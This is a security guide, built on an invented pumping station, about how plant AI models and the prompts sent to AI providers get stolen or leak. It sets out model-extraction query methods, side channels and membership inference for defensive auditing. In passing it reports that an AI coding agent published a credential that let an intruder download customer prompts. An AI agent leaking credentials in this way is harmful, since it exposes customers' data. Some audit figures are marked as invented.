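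Test copies can be easier still to query. Engineers often keep a second copy of a model to try changes without affecting operations. Nobody receives its alarms, and its owner may not log its use, since engineers are expected to give it strange inputs. If the copy is on a laptop, a thief can take the file and doesn't need to extract the model through queries. Visitors can only query a copy that is behind a web page on a test server, but they may be able to do so without limit.

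An edge device runs a model close to the equipment, for instance in the PLC cabinet at an unstaffed station such as Tarnwick. Outsiders may have no network route to it, but someone who breaks into the cabinet can carry the device away. The operators would probably notice when it stopped reporting, but by then the thief could have it on a workbench and be submitting inputs as fast as the hardware allows. A spare unit, or one the utility has sent away for repair, offers the same opportunity with less chance of discovery. Whether the thief can also read the model file depends mainly on whether the device encrypts its storage.

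If the file is unreadable, a thief might use a side channel to infer the model from physical traces of its computation. A chip's power consumption varies with the operations it performs and the numbers it handles, but measuring it usually requires a connection to the device's power supply. Electromagnetic emissions carry similar information, but the attacker normally needs a probe very close to the chip, sometimes with the casing open. Timing can require less access, since the attacker may only need to submit inputs and measure how long the answers take, or to run another program on the same hardware. Network delays make these measurements less precise.

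Laboratory work on side channels generally targets chips that the researchers own and can run repeatedly, conditions much closer to having a stolen device than to attacking a guarded one. A claimed accuracy also means little without knowing what the attacker recovered, because identifying the number and type of a network's layers is very different from recovering its weights. Knowing the layers of Tarnwick's autoencoder would help someone train a surrogate but reveal almost no process knowledge, and the scaling ranges and threshold may not pass through the monitored chip. For an operator with unencrypted backups, securing them is a higher priority than protecting against emissions.

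### Operational data stolen from industrial networks

Intruders have stolen plant information for years. The US non-profit MITRE catalogues techniques that attackers have used against industrial control systems in ATT&CK for ICS. The catalogue's entry *Theft of Operational Information* (2020) covers the theft of design documents, schedules and similar material, either for direct gain or to prepare later operations. A trained detector would fit this description, although the entry doesn't mention models.

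The most serious example in MITRE's entry is a 2025 series of attacks in Poland using wipers, programs that destroy data. According to MITRE, the attackers stole sensitive operational information and used it to plan their attack on OT systems. The entry also cites the Bowman Dam incident, in which intruders probed systems for operational data. CyOTE (2025), a US programme for industrial cybersecurity, places the Night Dragon intrusions into energy companies in the same category.

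Hanrahan and Lacy, of the industrial security company Dragos, explain why a thief might look for information in the OT network. Companies increasingly keep sensitive documents offline or in closely guarded parts of the office network, but a plant can't run without its recipes and set points, so these remain in the control system. Hanrahan and Lacy expect thieves to try the historian first because it gathers data over long periods. If its records lack context, operator screens are a likely next target because they show values in proper units.

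How long a thief must watch depends on the process. A batch plant completes one step before it begins the next, so the thief may have to observe a whole batch. In a continuous process the set points hardly change, and Hanrahan and Lacy think a few minutes of data could be enough with sufficient context. At Tarnwick, an intruder would need to see the tank fill and drain once to estimate the levels at which the pumps start and stop.

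Hanrahan and Lacy's main case is an attack on a German steel mill, which the country's federal information security office reported in 2014. The intruders entered the office network through a targeted email and moved into the plant network. Control components failed over several weeks, until the staff could no longer shut down a blast furnace properly and it suffered massive damage. Hanrahan and Lacy suggest, with low confidence, that the intruders wanted data from the historians and caused the damage by mistake. The known facts are also consistent with sabotage. Still, an intruder who doesn't understand a control system can probably break it while looking for information.

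None of these accounts lists a trained model among the stolen material. One reason may be that an intruder who has reached the historian can take the data itself, which is more complete than anything a detector retains. A model is a more attractive target when it is stored somewhere that doesn't give access to the historian, such as a vendor's repository or an off-site backup.

A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that they don't happen. Hanrahan and Lacy attribute the small number of known cases in operational technology (OT) partly to poorer monitoring than in office networks. Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to stress both the threat and the poor monitoring, but MITRE's *Detection of Theft of Operational Information* (2025) supports the point about detection, since it gives no standard way to detect the technique.

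### Prompts stolen from AI providers

Tarnwick's assistant might use a model hosted by an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for others. Each time an operator asked a question, the assistant would send the provider a prompt containing the question and the passages it had found in the document store. Someone who read those prompts could gradually collect the alarm manual without accessing the utility's network.

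A November 2026 study shows that outsiders steal prompts sent to general AI services, though it involved no industrial plant. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted canary tokens, bait that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, in two million prompts. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the researchers sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained its own web links and working login keys, including keys to empty cloud accounts, so when someone used a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

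Dragos found attackers stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and began testing some of the keys within hours. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

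Other leaks required no break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) covers an online marketplace where requests go to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. Dragos found that a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep customers' prompts. The researchers also sent prompts containing links to a Chinese AI lab's models, and the lab's systems opened the links in more than half of them. The systems also opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts for which the researchers had requested no data collection or "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider doesn't routinely store requests after processing them.

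Opened links are weaker evidence of theft than used keys, because an automated security scanner may open a link without any person reading the prompt. The AI company MiniMax gave this explanation after its monitoring system extracted links from customers' requests and visited some of them. Used keys probably understate the amount of theft, because a thief who wanted plant documents and ignored the keys would not have triggered the bait. At least three providers in the test were therefore breached.

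Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, which sells security products that include software supply-chain monitoring and so benefits if customers distrust their AI suppliers. But companies with the opposite interest have confirmed parts of the account. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many inference providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

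The provider Together AI acknowledged in *Security event* that customers' prompts had leaked. The company had collected the prompts as samples for software testing and stored them in a private repository. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent published a credential that opened the repository, and that an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials belonging to researchers. A customer who asked only where the provider ran its models would not have learned that it also kept prompts in this repository.

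A separate incident shows that an intruder may not need stored prompts. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), someone exploited a flaw in the software that runs the company's models and gained control of a server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. As Moore points out, a privacy setting that prevents storage doesn't protect against an attacker who is already inside.

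In these incidents the attackers took prompts and account data, and none of the companies reported the theft of a customer's model. The same access to a server would still help someone copy a hosted forecaster, because they could record other people's inputs and the model's outputs without submitting any queries. Every company that relays a request can see all of it, so Tarnwick's engineers need to ask their supplier which other companies handle the assistant's traffic. The supplier may not know. OpenRouter, for example, began technical checks of its network paths after the Dragos study to find out whether its providers were forwarding requests to third parties.

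## Testing how closely a model can be copied from its outputs

The access map shows who can obtain outputs from Tarnwick's models, but not how many outputs they would need to build a copy. Six outputs can be enough to copy a simple formula that returns exact numbers, while reconstructing a modest neural network exactly can take more than a million. Engineers can measure how many outputs their own models require by trying to copy them, provided they work on an isolated instance and never on the live plant.

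### Solving for a linear model

Suppose Tarnwick's demand forecaster were a linear model with five inputs. It would multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results to a constant, so the model would consist of six numbers. Each exact forecast would give an outsider one equation in those six unknowns, and six suitable queries would be enough to find them all. The simplest way is to set every input to zero and then raise one at a time.

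| Query | Degrees above 20°C | Rain (mm) | Weekend | Holiday | Visitors (hundreds) | Forecast (m³ a day) | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | Constant: 500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 506 | Temperature weight: 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 498 | Rain weight: −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 530 | Weekend weight: 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 520 | Holiday weight: 20 |
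| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 511 | Visitor weight: 11 |

A seventh query can check the assumption that the model is linear. For a weekend at 23°C with 5 mm of rain and 200 visitors, the copy predicts 500 + 18 − 10 + 30 + 22 = 560. If the real forecaster returns anything else, it isn't linear, and the outsider needs another method.

Some sets of six queries cannot separate the effects of the inputs. If the outsider always raised temperature by one degree with every hundred extra visitors, the forecasts would show only the combined effect of 17 cubic metres per step, not how much came from each.

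Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this method to logistic regression, which converts the value z of a linear formula into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). An attacker can recover z from p, using z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then solve the same kind of equations. The models were trained on artificial data and public records, none of which came from a plant. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested.

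The number of queries needed depends on the number of inputs, not on how much data the owner used. A linear forecaster based on ten years of Tarnwick's records is as easy to copy as one based on ten weeks. Withholding the scaling file may not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if a model begins with a linear step, an attacker can treat the scaling as part of the weights. If the service accepts temperatures in degrees and levels in metres, the attacker can therefore make a copy that works in the same units.

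The attacker has to know what kind of formula to solve for. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists knowledge of the model's design among the requirements for this attack. But a wrong guess is easy to correct, because the attacker can try several designs on the same outputs and keep the one that fits.

Decision trees need a different method. A tree compares its inputs with a series of thresholds and returns a fixed value at the end, so its output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. Tramèr and colleagues used these jumps to locate the thresholds in eight public trees, built from data such as tax records and bitcoin prices. They needed between 1,150 and 29,609 queries per tree when the service accepted queries with some values missing, and the copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.6 per cent of test cases. An operator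 with a tree-based model should check whether any threshold matches an operating limit, since that threshold may be more sensitive than any of the tree's predictions.

### Copying a model that returns only "alarm" or "no alarm"

The vendor might also sell a cheaper version of the linear forecaster that displays "alarm" if it predicts that tomorrow's demand will exceed 550 cubic metres and "no alarm" otherwise. An outsider could no longer work out the weights directly from the output, but could still find the inputs at which the output changes.

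With the other inputs at zero, 20°C gives no alarm and 40°C gives an alarm, so the boundary lies between them. The midpoint, 30°C, gives an alarm, which leaves 20 to 30°C. The next midpoint, 25°C, does not, which leaves 25 to 30°C. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original range, or about 0.02°C, around the true value of 28.33°C.

Five suitable boundary points determine the whole boundary. The model still has six unknown numbers, but multiplying them all by the same positive amount leaves every verdict unchanged, so only their ratios matter. Finding five points at ten queries each takes about fifty queries, plus those needed to find a first input on each side of the boundary. If alarms are rare, that initial search could take the most queries. The finished copy would reproduce the alarms but could not forecast demand in cubic metres.

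Real attacks have needed more queries than this minimum. Tramèr and colleagues tested a boundary search of this type on their logistic models and needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly fifty for each unknown number. The total depends partly on precision, since every further thousandfold improvement takes another ten queries per point. An attacker who can tolerate some errors needs fewer queries. The researchers reached over 99 per cent agreement with 827 queries by repeatedly training a copy and querying the inputs where its predictions were least certain.

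At one query a second, removing the numbers from the output lengthened an average attack from 41 seconds to 34 minutes. That delay does little to protect a linear model on a cloud service with no limit on queries. But copying a nonlinear model can take so many queries that a fiftyfold increase matters a great deal.

### Training a surrogate for a nonlinear model

Tarnwick's autoencoder is nonlinear, as are most modern forecasters. Their equations have no simple solution, so an attacker trains a surrogate model on the outputs instead.

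A copy of a small network can be nearly as good as an exact solution. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 unknown parameters that was trained on census records and returned a probability for each of five categories. They measured the copy's agreement with the original on held-out records and on random inputs.

| Queries | Agreement on held-out records | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|
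| 1,112 | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| 2,225 | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| 4,450 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

When similar networks returned only the most likely category, the researchers used an average of 108,200 queries per model and reached 99.2 per cent on held-out records. The attack on full probabilities did better with about a tenth as many queries, which was the largest number it used in the table.

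The attacker's choice of inputs can matter as much as the number of them. Choosing the inputs the current surrogate is least certain about worked well for linear models and some nonlinear ones, but for neural networks Tramèr and colleagues found little benefit over random inputs. The attacker can instead spread the queries so that each one covers a different part of the data.

Attackers can also train a surrogate on data that they never submit to the target. Jagielski and colleagues trained one on a large set of photographs of house numbers, but asked the target to label only 250 of them. Its fidelity was 96.4 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for a surrogate trained only on 4,000 labelled images. Someone with a copy of Tarnwick's historian records and a few hundred detector outputs would be in a similar position. It is uncertain how well the technique would work there, because it relies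 partly on altering images in ways that don't change their meaning, and there is no obvious equivalent of mirroring a photograph for a pressure reading.

### Why exact recovery is harder than high fidelity

A surrogate trained on a model's outputs tends to fall short of perfect fidelity, even under ideal conditions. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with small pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the target's exact training images and training method, and in some runs even the same random starting values. Fidelity stayed between 93.1 and 93.7 per cent on ordinary test images, but was only 59 to 66 per cent on random inputs. Small random variations in training, even in the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers, are enough to make two networks differ slightly.

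To get past this limit, the researchers calculated the weights directly. They targeted networks with one hidden layer, whose units output zero until their input reaches a threshold, after which the output rises in a straight line. If an attacker moves steadily through the possible inputs, the network's output follows a chain of straight segments. Each bend marks where one unit switches on or off, and the change in slope there reveals the ratios between that unit's weights.

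The direct method took about 150,000 queries to copy a network with 12,500 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. For a network with 100,000 parameters, it took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two images in 10,000. At one query a second, these attacks would take 42 hours and two weeks respectively. The method requires outputs with many decimal places, and this 2019 version could not handle deeper networks. It poses little threat to a plant whose model returns rounded values or only a classification.

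It is hard to check that two networks are equivalent, even with both sets of weights. Jagielski and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes a later attack, which the researchers tested by comparing outputs on a billion inputs per network. They also tried to prove limits on the error, but one technique failed on some networks and another was practical only for small ones. An engineer testing a plant's model will therefore report measured agreement on chosen inputs, and should not expect to prove equivalence or rule it out.

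### Recurrent networks and hourly sensor data

Recurrent networks suit plant data because they read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. In *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) copied a widely used type, long short-term memory (LSTM). One of their targets forecast air quality, using 72 hours of hourly sensor readings for six values to predict the same six for the next hour. These outdoor measurements did not come from a plant, but they resemble historian data more closely than photographs do.

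The researchers scored each model by R², which compares its errors with those of a crude forecast that always gives the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the crude forecast's squared errors).

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The original model, trained on ten months of data, scored 0.899 on readings from the following year. An attacker with only three months of data and access to the original's forecasts built a surrogate that scored 0.872. Three months of hourly readings contain roughly 2,100 72-hour windows, so the attacker needed at most that many distinct queries.

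However, much of the surrogate's skill may not have come from the original model. The correct answer to a forecast is the next reading in the time series, so anyone with recordings can train a forecaster without querying the original. Takemura and colleagues compared surrogates trained with and without the original's forecasts. The forecasts generally improved the score, but they did not help when the attacker's own three months of data were a poor basis for training, as July to September were. For Tarnwick, this suggests limiting access to the forecaster will achieve little against someone who already has the flow records.

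The study reports the surrogates' accuracy but not their fidelity, so it is unclear how often they repeated the original's mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers fed pictures of handwritten digits to a network one row at a time. The original, an LSTM, classified 97.3 per cent of the test digits correctly, and the best surrogate with a simpler recurrent design classified 97.5 per cent correctly. The two models could have agreed on anywhere from 94.8 per cent of the digits, if they never got the same one wrong, to 99.8 per cent, if the surrogate made only mistakes that the original also made.

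### Graph networks with few queries

Graph networks classify each item in a network, such as a product or a published paper, from its own attributes and those of its neighbours. Two recent studies copied these models using only the final label for each item. Both used data from social, academic, reference or shopping networks.

Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, divided the surrogate into two parts. The first summarises each item and its neighbours, and the second turns the summary into a label. They built the first part without queries, leaving its weights random in one setting and training it on the attacker's own unlabelled data in the other. They then clustered the summaries and queried one typical item from each cluster. With 100 queries, choosing items this way raised fidelity by 2 to 6 percentage points over random choice. With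 ten queries, one type of surrogate reached accuracies of 58 to 70 per cent on three citation networks, where the originals scored 72 to 83 per cent.

Random weights can work because most of the accuracy comes from the structure of the data. In earlier research that the study cites, a network with an untrained first part classified Reddit posts with 93.3 per cent accuracy, against 94.0 per cent after training. Podhajski and colleagues also assume that the attacker has data from the same source as the target's training data. For a plant, this would mean already having its records.

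*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) limited the attacker to 5 per cent of the items and the connections among them. It measured fidelity both overall and near the decision boundary, where the original model's two most likely labels differed in probability by less than 0.2.

| Study | Data | Queries | Overall fidelity | Fidelity near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podhajski and colleagues | Five social, academic, shopping and reference networks | 100 | 74–93% | Not reported |
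| Song and colleagues | Citations between papers | 135 | 74–76% | 33–42% |
| Song and colleagues | Computer products bought together | 687 | 73–89% | 31–60% |

The ranges cover different datasets in the first row and different designs of the original model in the other two. When Song and colleagues raised the budget from 1 to 20 per cent of the items, fidelity rose throughout, but on most datasets it rose little once the budget passed 10 per cent.

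The gap between the last two columns matters when judging a copied detector, because a surrogate can agree with the original on most inputs and still be wrong on most inputs near the decision boundary. An attacker needs accurate predictions on those inputs to learn how large a disturbance the detector will tolerate.

The query budgets do not transfer to a plant. A graph detector for the SWaT testbed has 51 sensors and actuators, so 5 per cent of them would be two or three. Such a detector works on one small, fixed graph whose readings change over time, so the attacker's budget is counted in moments or time windows, not items in the graph.

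### What carries over to plant data

The basic procedure applies to any model that returns outputs. But plant readings differ from photographs and citation networks in several ways, most of which make high fidelity harder to achieve outside normal operation.

The first difficulty is that input readings are correlated. Suppose that in Tarnwick's records every extra degree comes with another hundred visitors. A copy with a temperature weight of 17 and a visitor weight of 0 would then fit every recorded forecast as well as the true weights of 6 and 11. On a day ten degrees above the baseline with no visitors, it would forecast 110 cubic metres too much. Outlet pressure and flow are also correlated whenever the pumps run normally. A surrogate trained on recordings can match the detector on all of them and still differ from it when a valve closes and the correlation breaks. Someone who can submit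 made-up inputs can separate the effects, so the audit has to record whether the assumed attacker can submit them.

Successive readings also repeat much of the same information. If a detector reads twelve time steps at once, each window shares eleven of them with the next. Ten thousand consecutive readings from Tarnwick are therefore equivalent to far fewer than 10,000 unrelated photographs, and they might include no winter data.

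Alarms are also scarce, and a surrogate cannot learn a label that is missing from its training data. If 2 per cent of inputs set off an alarm, 100 random queries will produce two alarms on average, but there is a 13 per cent chance that they will produce none. Song and colleagues had the same problem with citation data, where the 135 queries to one design of the original model returned no example of one of the seven categories.

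A list of random numbers would contain many physically impossible combinations of readings, such as Tarnwick's tank filling while both pumps are off. Low fidelity on these hardly matters for a forecaster. It matters for a detector, which is supposed to flag falsified readings, because those may well be impossible. Random numbers are still a poor test for a detector, since recorded faults, commissioning tests and simulated disturbances are closer to what it would encounter.

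Models with a memory or an averaging window need whole sequences as inputs. A forecasting model that reads 72 hours of data would need 288 sets of readings from Tarnwick for each query. An engineer can submit these sequences to a test copy one after another and reset the model between them.

### Surrogates with the same fidelity can behave differently

A single fidelity figure does not show where a surrogate disagrees with the original model. Two surrogates that each have a fidelity of 0.96 could disagree with the original in entirely different parts of the data, and so differ from each other on up to 8 per cent of inputs.

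Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, tested model extraction on census records, medical images and financial text. For each dataset, they trained one target model and extracted a copy, or surrogate, with each of two attack methods. They then made thousands of slightly different versions of each surrogate by randomly switching off between 1 and 10 per cent of its internal connections or units (dropout). They measured disagreement with a reference model in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single version differs from the reference model. Ambiguity is the share on which at least one version differs.

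On chest X-rays, fidelity to the target was close to 0.96 at every level of dropout. No single version differed from the reference on more than about 4 per cent of the images, but ambiguity ranged from 30 to 74 per cent, depending on the attack and the amount of dropout.

The larger figures are less alarming than they sound, because ambiguity counts an image if even one version in 5,000 differs from the reference. If 25 versions each differed from the reference on a separate set of 40 images out of 1,000, ambiguity would be 100 per cent, even though each version agreed with the reference 96 per cent of the time. The versions also all come from small disturbances to one surrogate, not from independent thefts. Baltz and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because separate attacks with different designs would probably vary more. That seems likely, but they did not test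 it.

The study does establish its main point, that a surrogate can have high fidelity without being interchangeable with the original. On some of the census data, surrogates with similar fidelity also distributed their errors differently between racial groups. Similarly, two copies of Tarnwick's detector might match it equally well overall, but one could be unreliable whenever a pump starts and the other whenever the tank is nearly full. This is a reason to measure fidelity separately for each operating state.

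### Auditing an isolated copy

An extraction audit is a controlled attempt to copy a model, which shows the operator how much its outputs reveal. Engineers should run it on a computer with no connection to the plant, the historian or the vendor's service. They need the complete model, including its scaling file, threshold and averaging window, because an attacker would see the combined output of all these parts.

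The engineers first decide whose access to imitate. Tarnwick's access map suggests two cases for the autoencoder, an equipment vendor who can see sensor readings and alarms, and a historian user who, like some at the plant, can also see the detector's numerical error. For each case, the engineers record which inputs the person could submit or observe, what the outputs look like, what other plant data the person holds and whether the person knows the detector's design. The prudent assumption is that they do, since an attacker can try several designs on the same outputs.

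Next, the engineers set query budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 before they see any results. Someone who can only watch the live system would need 104 days to collect 10,000 readings, while a thief with an edge device on a workbench might make that many queries in an afternoon.

The engineers then train several surrogates at each budget, with different random starting values and more than one design. Testing only one design could make a model look safer than it is. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Takemura and colleagues needed 1,375 training images to reach 90.3 per cent accuracy with a simple recurrent surrogate, but only 500 with an LSTM.

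The engineers should also assign whole weeks or months of data to either the training set or the test set, and keep all the readings from one fault together. If they assign individual readings at random, nearly every test reading will be almost identical to one in the training set, and the measured fidelity will be too high.

Fidelity should be reported separately for normal and abnormal periods. Suppose the test set contains 9,800 normal readings and 200 abnormal ones, and a surrogate matches the detector's verdict on 9,751 of the normal readings and 132 of the abnormal ones. Overall fidelity is 98.8 per cent, but fidelity on the abnormal readings is only 66 per cent. The engineers should also count how many of the detector's missed faults the surrogate misses too, because a saboteur would look for these shared blind spots. If the output is a number, the average difference between the two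 models' outputs is more informative than the share of matching verdicts.

These figures mean little without a comparison, most importantly with a model trained without any outputs from the target. For Tarnwick's detector, this would be a new autoencoder trained only on the readings that the assumed attacker could record. Jagielski and colleagues copied a photograph classifier trained on a billion images, and measured agreement using the models' five most likely labels. With about 130,000 queries, one surrogate reached 84.2 per cent agreement, but the same network trained on publicly available labels, with no queries, reached 83.0 per cent.

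As a second comparison, the engineers train a twin of the detector on its full original data with new random starting values. The twin shows how closely ordinary training can reproduce the detector when all the training data is available. A surrogate could match the detector even more closely than the twin does, because the surrogate also learns from the detector's outputs.

The results for Tarnwick might look like this. The figures are invented.

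| Outputs obtained | Normal periods | Abnormal periods, verdicts only | Abnormal periods, numerical error visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (recordings only) | 98.9% | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 53% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 58% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 66% | 88% |
| Twin trained on the full data | 99.6% | 91% | 91% |

Fidelity on normal periods barely changes from row to row, so an audit that reported only that column would not show how much the outputs help someone copy the model. On abnormal periods, someone who sees the numerical error gains 36 points of fidelity from 10,000 outputs, compared with 14 for someone who sees only verdicts. The utility could reasonably restrict access to the error before dealing with the alarm log. If the first row had already shown 85 per cent, hiding the outputs would have achieved little, and the utility would have done better to focus on the recordings.

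Small differences in such a table are not reliable. With 200 abnormal readings, the standard error of a 66 per cent figure is about 3 percentage points if every reading is independent, and larger if many readings come from the same fault. The gap between 52 and 53 per cent could therefore easily be chance. The report should state how many separate faults the test covered and give the range across surrogates as well as the best result. It should also present the whole curve of fidelity against budget, because a result at one budget doesn't show whether another thousand outputs would raise fidelity by 1 percentage point or 20.

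Low fidelity in an audit shows only that these engineers failed to make a good copy with the methods and budgets they had. A more skilled attacker might succeed, so the result is a minimum estimate of how closely the detector can be copied from its outputs. A successful surrogate is itself a copy of the detector, so the engineers should either delete it and the recorded outputs or add both to the inventory and protect them like the original.

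## Testing what a model reveals about its training data

An extraction audit measures how well someone could copy Tarnwick's detector, but someone who makes a poor copy may still learn facts about the readings used to train the original. Engineers need separate tests for this leakage. They can check whether a model's outputs reveal a general fact about the plant or show that a particular site's records were in the training data. In federated learning, they can also check whether someone could reconstruct a site's readings from its updates. Researchers have run most of these tests on image and text models. Several newer studies test forecasting models, but mainly with electricity-meter data, which is only indirect evidence about pumps and valves.

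### Household traits inferred from forecasters

*A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy* (Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2023) tested property inference, which seeks general facts about a model's training data, on electricity forecasters for 4,233 households in Ireland. Each household's forecaster was trained on half-hourly meter readings that covered 536 days on average. The assumed attacker could query a household's forecaster and knew its general type of network, but had neither its weights nor the household's meter readings. The attacker also had meter readings and survey answers from other households.

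The attacker first trains a forecaster, called a shadow model, for each of these other households. The attacker then gives each shadow model random numbers as input, feeds its forecast back in as the next input, and repeats this many times. The final output, called a signature, should depend more on the patterns the model has learned than on the random start. Because the attacker knows which of these households have children, for example, they can train a classifier to recognise the signatures of homes with children. Finally, the attacker obtains signatures from the target's forecaster and runs the classifier on them.

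Aly and colleagues gave the attacker 80 per cent of the households and tested the attack on the rest. They scored each classifier by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random household with the trait above a random household without it. Guessing scores 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. For comparison, they trained the same type of classifier directly on the meter readings.

| Trait | AUC from the forecaster | AUC from the readings |
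|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Has children | 76.7 | 82.5 |
| Chief earner retired | 74.1 | 84.2 |
| Has a games console | 74.0 | 80.1 |
| Cooks with electricity | 68.3 | 75.7 |
| Has a desktop computer | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Age of house | 63.8 | 71.2 |
| Type of house | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The paper reports a mean AUC of 71.44 from the forecasters and 77.06 from the readings. (The eight forecaster scores average 71.22, a negligible difference.) Compared with guessing, querying a forecaster therefore gave the attacker about four-fifths of the advantage that the readings would have given. Aly and colleagues conclude that forecasting models need the same protection as the data. This advice is sound, but a better classifier might have found more in the readings, and an AUC of 71 is far from certainty about any one home.

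At Tarnwick, an attacker might want to know whether the station has a standby pump. The household result is weak evidence that the same kind of attack would reveal this. That attack relied on thousands of similar homes with known traits, whereas pumping stations differ widely and their owners rarely publish equipment lists alongside operating data. A vendor that serves hundreds of stations might have enough examples, but an outsider probably would not.

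The fact also has to affect the readings. Living alone changes a home's electricity use every day, but a standby pump that never runs has no effect on the readings. If the operators ran it for an hour every Monday, a forecaster might learn the pattern. Factory electricity forecasters are probably the closest industrial equivalent to the household models, since a factory's energy meters can reveal its schedules, machine cycles and production volume. Liu and colleagues note this about the meters but did not test whether a forecaster reveals the same things.

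An operator who repeats the test on an industrial model should also compare the result with a guess based on public information, such as the size of the town. A score of 70 is little cause for concern if anyone could get the same score without the model.

### Membership inference as a game

Researchers define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on data from randomly chosen sites, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or one from a site that was not included. The attacker can query the model and must say whether the record came from the training data. Over many rounds, the true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of outside records that the attacker mistakes for training records.

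The attacker in this game already holds the record, so winning gives them no new readings. They could learn that a vendor's model was trained on Tarnwick's data, and therefore probably which vendor the utility uses. For the operator, the game is mainly a test of how much a model has memorised, since memorised data may also be vulnerable to other attacks.

Models often forecast their training records slightly better than new ones. A small error alone proves little, though, because some records, such as a quiet winter night, are easy for any model. The likelihood-ratio test allows for this. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and others without it, measures each one's error on the record, and fits a bell curve to each group's errors. The score is then

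likelihood ratio = (height of the "with" curve at the target's error) / (height of the "without" curve at the target's error).

Suppose shadow forecasters trained on one of Tarnwick's records have an average error of 4 cubic metres on it, and those trained without it have an average error of 7. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the vendor's forecaster has an error of 4.5, it lies 0.5 standard deviations from the first average and 2.5 from the second. This error is e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³, or about 20, times as likely if the record was in the training data. The attacker claims membership whenever this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the attacker makes fewer false claims but misses more true members.

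### Single records and whole sites

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test and several others to two types of forecaster, an LSTM and the newer N-HiTS. The researchers used two datasets, one of hospital patients' brain-wave recordings (EEG) and one of Portuguese customers' electricity use. They call these customers households, but they excluded any whose electricity use was as low as an ordinary home's, so many may have been businesses.

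In each run, 20 people or customers supplied the training data and another 20 served as outsiders. Each record covered 120 time steps, 100 as input and 20 to forecast. In the "user-level" version of the game, the attacker had all of one customer's records and multiplied the records' scores together. This version is more relevant to a plant because a customer with its own meter resembles a site.

The table gives the highest true-positive rate any attack achieved, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent for single records and with no false positives for whole users. In each pair, the first figure is for an attacker who could train shadow models on data from the users under test, and the second is for an attacker who had only other users' data.

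| Data | Forecaster | Single record | Whole user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | N-HiTS | 23.3% / 2.4% | 100% / 42% |
| EEG | LSTM | 3.8% / 2.1% | 41% / 19% |
| Electricity | N-HiTS | 6.7% / 0.9% | 73% / 13% |
| Electricity | LSTM | 4.8% / 1.3% | 38% / 9% |

Whole users are easier to identify than single records because weak evidence accumulates. If each of 100 independent records had a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, their product would be about 131. Neighbouring records in this study shared 119 of their 120 time steps, so they were not independent, and multiplying their scores overstates the attacker's confidence. Still, an audit that tested only single records would have missed most of the exposure. On the EEG data, the attacks also worked well when the attacker held only a small fraction of a person's records.

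Johansson and colleagues varied the forecast horizon of the N-HiTS electricity forecaster from 5 to 80 hours and found that longer forecasts generally exposed single records more. For whole customers, one attack kept improving as the horizon grew, but the likelihood-ratio attacks peaked at about 20 hours. Leakage fell as the researchers raised the number of training customers from 10 to 40. A vendor that trains one forecaster for five utilities may therefore expose each of them more than one that trains a forecaster for hundreds, although the study did not test groups that large.

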